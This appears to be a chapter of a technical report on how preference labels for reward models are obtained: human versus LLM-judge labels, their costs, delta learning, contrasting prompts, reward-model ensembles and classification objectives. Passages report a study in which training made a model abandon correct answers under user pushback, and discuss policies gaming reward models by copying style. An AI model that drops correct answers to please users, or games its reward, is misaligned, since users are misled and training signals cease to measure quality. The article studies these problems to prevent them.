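People working without tools added 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference between the batches of pairs before the experiment. Most of the gain came when people had tools, including strong language models. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining people with models than for human labels alone.

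Skywork-Reward-V2 trained a separate reward model on each popular dataset. The model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels averaged 68.2% over the seven benchmarks, slightly below the 68.8% of the model trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. A model trained on all the public datasets combined averaged 68.9%.

### Where LLM judges remain in the process

Skywork-Reward-V2 needs no judge once it is trained, but language models took part in almost every step of preparing its data:

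- LLM judges had supplied many of the original labels in the public datasets.
- LLMs wrote the guidelines for individual pairs that annotators and judges followed.
- Annotators consulted models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For objective questions, an LLM often checked the answers in advance.
- LLM judges, including closed ones, labelled the silver pairs.
- LLM judges also decided second-stage cases in which the reward model disagreed with the existing label.

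Skywork-Reward-V2 is evidence that a scalar reward model can learn from very good labels, but only weak evidence that developers can get such labels without judges. A company that wants to repeat the process would also have to consider the closed judges' terms of use. HelpSteer3 avoids both problems, but its reward models are less accurate.

Skywork-Reward-V2 says that running the latest reasoning models over the whole dataset was too expensive. Stronger judges might need less human guidance than the judges of mid-2025 did.

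### A reward model trained for one kind of task

General benchmarks may understate how well a Bradley-Terry model can do on a task it was trained for. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with websites built by coding agents. The data comes from Arena, a company whose users compare the work of two anonymous models and vote. The reward model, built from Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on 20,160 earlier votes and tested on 6,858 pairs from July 2026, so it had to judge the work of newer agents.

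The prompted judges were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna. From the code alone, the reward model agreed with the voters 68.2% of the time and Gemini 65.6%. The researchers then had another model click through each website and gave the judges a recording. Agreement rose to 70.2% for the reward model and 69.1% for Gemini. (Elsewhere the paper gives 69.7% and 70.8% for the reward model, apparently for versions that read more of the code.)

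With recordings, the reward model leads the two judges by only one or two points. Chi and colleagues chose both judges for their low cost, so a stronger judge might have beaten the reward model. Recordings of the website in use raised Gemini's score by 3.5 points, more than the reward model's lead over Gemini.

The researchers also trained website-building policies with two Bradley-Terry models, one that had learned from code alone and one from recordings alone. The policy trained with the recording-based model wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, against 81.3% for the other policy. Code-only reward models tend to favour long programs, so changing a scalar model's input can remove some of the bias that people often blame on its design. To save money, the recordings used in training showed random clicking rather than a model operating the site.

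### Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench 2

The scores below come from the Skywork team and from studies by Chen, Malik, Zhang and their colleagues. LMUnit is a generative reward model that checks answers against written criteria:

| Model | Design | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, with reversed pairs | Bradley-Terry | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Bradley-Terry | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, 72B | generative | 82.1 |
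| Qwen3.5-27B | prompted judge | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 79.5 |
| Mix-GRM, 8B | generative | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted judge | 76.5 |

Prompting can close the gap. With Lail and Markham's repeated scoring and added criteria, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% on the five domains other than ties, where the two Skywork models average 84.7% and 87.1%. A small, well-prompted judge from late 2025 is therefore about as accurate as the best Bradley-Terry models here. These figures don't include the strongest judges of late 2026, which may well score higher.

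More data did little to improve the Skywork model at following exact instructions, its weakest domain. Adding the reversed pairs raised its instruction-following score only from 66.2% to 67.8%, while its mathematics score rose from 77.6% to 83.1%.

### What human labels cost beside judge calls

The Skywork team estimates that a human label cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a total cost of $8,000 to $82,000. The estimate is probably low, because some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay.

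Wang and colleagues don't report what HelpSteer3 cost. At least three people judged each pair, for a total of more than 121,000 judgments. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per human label, these would cost about $81,000, and specialists who also write explanations surely cost more.

Judge calls are cheaper per pair, but the developer pays for them again in each training run. Huang and colleagues paid about 1.8 cents per pair for GPT-4's labels. At that price, judging all 116,736 comparisons in one of Xu and colleagues' runs would cost about $2,100, so $81,000 would pay for 38 such runs. Methods that use many calls can cost more than $81,000 in a single run. The most expensive version of *RRC* uses 512 calls per prompt, so a run on 20,000 prompts would cost about $184,000 at the same price per call.

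For general chat, a developer doesn't have to pay for either, because HelpSteer3 and the Skywork models are free to download. Buying labels makes more sense for a specialised task. At the Skywork team's prices, 20,160 labels, the number of votes in Chi and colleagues' set, would cost $2,000 to $14,000. Arena collected its votes from people who were already using the site.

A developer can also combine human labels with a judge's labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* includes a sample budget of $50,000, assuming 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a judge's label guided by human examples, and 1 cent for a pair labeled in the automatic stage. Half the budget goes to 50,000 human labels, and the rest is meant to cover 500,000 guided labels and several million automatic ones. But the guided labels alone would use up that second half. Cutting them to 250,000 would leave enough for 1.25 million automatic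 pairs, or about 1.5 million pairs in all.

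## Delta learning and other methods that need no judge

Developers don't need the LLM judges that Skywork's team used if they infer each label from how they produced the two answers. If a strong model wrote one answer and a weak model wrote the other, the strong model's answer is probably better, so developers can label it as preferred without having a judge compare the two.

### Preferring the larger model's answer

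*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Tülu 3, an openly documented chatbot. In Tülu 3's original recipe, models of up to 72 billion parameters answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the preferred one.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but had one small model write all the preferred answers and an even smaller one write all the rejected ones. Both recipes trained the policy with direct preference optimisation, so neither involved a reward model. The table shows averages over 11 tests:

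| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original, labelled by GPT-4o | several models | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of small models did as well as the original data. Its 0.4-point lead comes mostly from AlpacaEval 2.0, which a GPT-4 model grades. The starting model had already learned from some of GPT-4o's answers, so the recipe removes strong models only from the preference stage.

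Qwen 2.5 3B was no better than Tülu overall, so Tülu could hardly have improved by imitating it. A smaller experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that a model trained on preferences instead learns the direction of the difference between two answers, and can go far beyond both. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. It wrote 4.4 after being trained to imitate answers with three headings, but 81.1 after being trained to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, making almost every word a heading.

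Model size was a fairly good substitute for GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on its labels for the same pairs gave 62.9%, slightly less than the 63.4% from size alone. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved until the average quality gap between the paired answers reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that training made good answers less likely because even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own.

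### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove that the method can work in a simple classification problem. Each input is a list of d random numbers with a yes-or-no label, and each model is a direction in d-dimensional space. A model's strength, α, is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one, so α is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses.

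Training a student to prefer the labels of teacher c to those of a weaker teacher r moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. With the right amount of training, the student improves if κ is positive:

κ = (α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) − α₀ × s

Here α₀ is the student's strength, and s measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, their strengths are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The first term is then about 0.10, so training helps if s is below about 0.12.

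If the teachers' errors point in random directions, s is usually close to zero when d is large. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student, even though both teachers are weaker than the student.

The assumption of random directions is doubtful, because language models learn from much of the same text and so probably share many errors. If both teachers make an error equally often, it cancels out of the difference between them, and the training signal does not correct it in the student. If the stronger teacher makes an error more often than the weaker one, the student can learn it.

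### A flaw that no single pair shows

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes using delta learning on a large scale to train the open Olmo 3 models. Training on high-contrast pairs came after imitation learning and before reinforcement learning, and the paper reports larger gains from reinforcement learning when this stage came first. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, for the reasoning version of another model. It reports that the first run made the model less accurate, and that the pairs helped only after the developers switched off a mechanism that spreads work across the model's parts.

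The makers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 without long reasoning used 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 in its preference stage. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that this stage made the model much more likely to give in to users. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before the preference stage and 32% of the time after it.

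Most of the increase came from the delta-learning pairs, which alone produced a rate of 35%. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student learned this difference along with the difference in quality. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the full dataset was multi-turn conversations, and none showed a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. The preferred answers endorsed the user's view 5.9% of the time, slightly less often than the rejected ones (6.4%). Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it.

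Training only on the GPT-judged pairs caused less than half the increase. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because many models wrote those answers, so no single model's habits dominated the preferred answers. They recommend choosing models that give in about equally often, or using a judge to select answers from a large pool.

### Whether the same pairs could train a reward model

A reward model trained on delta-learning pairs would have to learn what makes an answer good, but it could get the labels right by learning which model wrote the answer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how easy this shortcut is. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as the use of headings. If the larger model uses it in a share p of its answers and the smaller model in a share q, a classifier that looks only at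 this feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy:

accuracy = 1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the larger model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone give the right label for 70% of pairs. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because the difference between the models stays the same.

The shortcuts in real pairs were large. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while the preferred answer was longer in 55% of pairs in a dataset with many models and a judge. Two Olmo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier could still use formatting to tell their answers to mathematics questions apart quite well. For another pair of models, it separated the answers perfectly.

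Curci and colleagues also got much worse results from delta learning than Geng and colleagues. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on the judged dataset and on versions with answers from single pairs of models. The judged data raised the model's average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by a mean of 0.1. Geng and colleagues had matched the results of a judged dataset, but they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and used a different pair of Qwen models. Neither study shows whether the size of the trained model or the choice of pair explains the difference.

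Curci and colleagues drew the answers from nine models, ranked by their benchmark scores. This helped three of the four student models they tried, though it did not work as well as the judged data. A reward model would probably benefit from this variety too, because any one model's style would be harder to learn.

The shortcut could do more damage in a reward model than in direct preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning keeps searching for answers that score highly, so a policy could raise its score by copying the larger model's style. The reward model would also have to rank answers that all come from the policy, where knowing how to tell two other models apart doesn't help. The pairs are useful only if the larger model's answers are usually better and quality predicts the labels more reliably than style does.

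In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), Kim, Bae and colleagues had already trained a reward model on similar pairs. They ranked answers from LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, assuming that larger models with more example conversations in their prompts would answer better. This assumption was often wrong, and the wrong labels made training unstable.

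They therefore discarded preferred answers that were unusually short or began with phrases such as "I don't know". They also trained a second reward model on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and kept only the labels it agreed with. The method needed no LLM judge but relied on information from people.

The finished reward model chose the better answer on 76.0% of a 221-item test of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Reinforcement learning with it raised a chatbot's score on the same test from 67.8% to 68.8%, a gain of about two items. The chatbot improved more on a multiple-choice test of common falsehoods, from 31.5% to 38.0%. The reward model was therefore usable, but these results are from 2023 and come from weak models.

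### RLCD: labels from contrasting prompts

Using one model for both answers removes the difference between two models' styles. In RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave the same model two versions of each prompt, one asking, for example, for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one. They labelled the answer to the first version as preferred. The two versions differed by only a word or two, so that the answers would differ as little as possible in other ways.

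Yang and colleagues used these pairs to train a preference model, then trained a policy with it. For comparison, they trained another preference model in the manner of *Constitutional AI*, with LLaMA judging its own answers to ordinary prompts. The table shows how often each preference model agreed with 2,000 human labels:

| Model that wrote the pairs | Source of the labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
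|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | its own verdicts | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | the prompts | 52.4 | 64.4 |
| LLaMA 30B | its own verdicts | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA 30B | the prompts | 55.9 | 66.7 |

The labels from prompts did better in every comparison, but on harmlessness the preference models were only slightly better than guessing.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a prompt's label can be wrong because the model misunderstands the instruction or because of chance in sampling. The instruction may also make no difference. A model told to be harmful may still answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and the label then favours one of two equally good answers. Even a correct label may teach the preference model something unintended. If requests for unhelpful answers usually produce short ones,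 the preference model can learn to reward length.

Contrasting prompts also tend to produce obvious differences between answers. This makes the labels more reliable, but the preference model then trains on few close comparisons, which are common when it ranks several answers from one policy.

Labels from contrasting prompts had less advantage over a judge's labels when the model was larger. Yang and colleagues also had LLaMA judge the answers to the contrasting prompts, trained a second policy on its verdicts, and used GPT-4 to compare the two policies. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the prompts' labels in 86% of comparisons on both harmlessness and helpfulness. With the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, it preferred that policy in 55% of comparisons on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness. Today's open models are much better judges than either LLaMA, so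 a developer who can run one has less reason to rely on prompts for labels.

### Combining reward models trained on the same labels

Developers can also try to get more from the labels they already have. One method is to train several reward models on the same pairs, with different random starting values, and combine their scores. Suppose three reward models score two answers like this:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
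|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| B | 4.8, 4.2, 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Averaging the scores favours B, but taking the lowest score favours A, because a low score from one model is enough to reject B. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, so it also penalises answers that the models score differently.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested these rules with a separate "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. The two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Averaging did not prevent it when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small drift penalty to eliminate it.

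Running three reward models takes three times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, in which three scoring layers share one language model. It did about as well as three separate reward models. By 2025, Xu and colleagues were measuring uncertainty with a single model, partly because the undetermined constant in scalar scores makes disagreement between models hard to interpret. The cautious rules have the same problem, since the lowest score means little unless the models' scores are on a common scale.

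Weight averaging combines several reward models by averaging their parameters instead of their scores. The developer starts the models from the same language model and trains them separately. Running the averaged model takes no more compute than running one reward model. *Rewarded soups* (2023) attributes part of the benefit of averaging to lower variance, but its experiments averaged policies, so they don't measure the gain for reward models.

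Like Kohli's panel of judges, both methods work best against errors that differ between models. If all three reward models in the example had learned to overrate long answers, B might have scored 4.8, 4.2 and 4.6, and it would have won under every rule.

Reward models trained on the same pairs are likely to share such errors, because they can all learn the same misleading pattern in the labels. Training them on different data should help more.

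### Classification instead of comparison

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) kept the labels but changed the training objective. They split each pair into two examples, a winner and a loser, and trained a classifier to predict from one answer whether it had won. The score is the classifier's log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), so answers given a 75% and a 40% chance of having won score 1.10 and −0.41. Selecting the best answer only requires scores that rank the answers correctly, so the scores don't have to give accurate probabilities for each comparison.

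This approach discards information about the opponent. A mediocre answer counts as a winner if its opponent was worse and as a loser if its opponent was better. A Bradley-Terry model takes the opponent into account, but a wrong label then directly affects the comparison of two particular answers.

Sun and colleagues compared the objectives in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models both to label the pairs and to measure the quality of the best answer out of 500. Classification generally did better, and its results fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. The Bradley-Terry objective did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

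The reward models in these tests were small classifiers that read a language model's fixed internal representation of each answer, so the results may not apply when a developer trains the whole language model. The simulated labellers also made random mistakes, mostly on pairs of similar quality. A real judge that consistently prefers longer answers makes systematic mistakes, and a classifier can learn that preference as easily as a Bradley-Terry model can. Classification would be an especially poor choice for delta-learning pairs, because predicting which answers won would mean predicting which model wrote them.

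Sun and colleagues got another improvement by comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the label unreliable, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. The gain was largest when answers to the same prompt were most alike. But this method needs new labels, and someone has to compare answers to unrelated tasks, such as a good poem and a mediocre proof.

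### Facts that the pairs don't teach

None of these methods adds facts that are missing from the pairs. If both the larger and the smaller model make the "entanglement" mistake from RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, the label depends on some other difference between the answers, and training on the pair doesn't teach a reward model to score either answer lower for the mistake. The same is true of using three reward models or a classifier.

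Even when the larger model is more accurate, the pairs can give only a weak signal about correctness. Suppose the larger model gets such details right in 55% of its answers and the smaller model in 45%. By Curci and colleagues' formula, correctness then predicts the label for 55% of pairs, while the headings in the earlier example predict it for 70%. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn more about headings than about physics. To teach the detail, a developer needs pairs that differ in little else and a reliable way to tell which answer is right.
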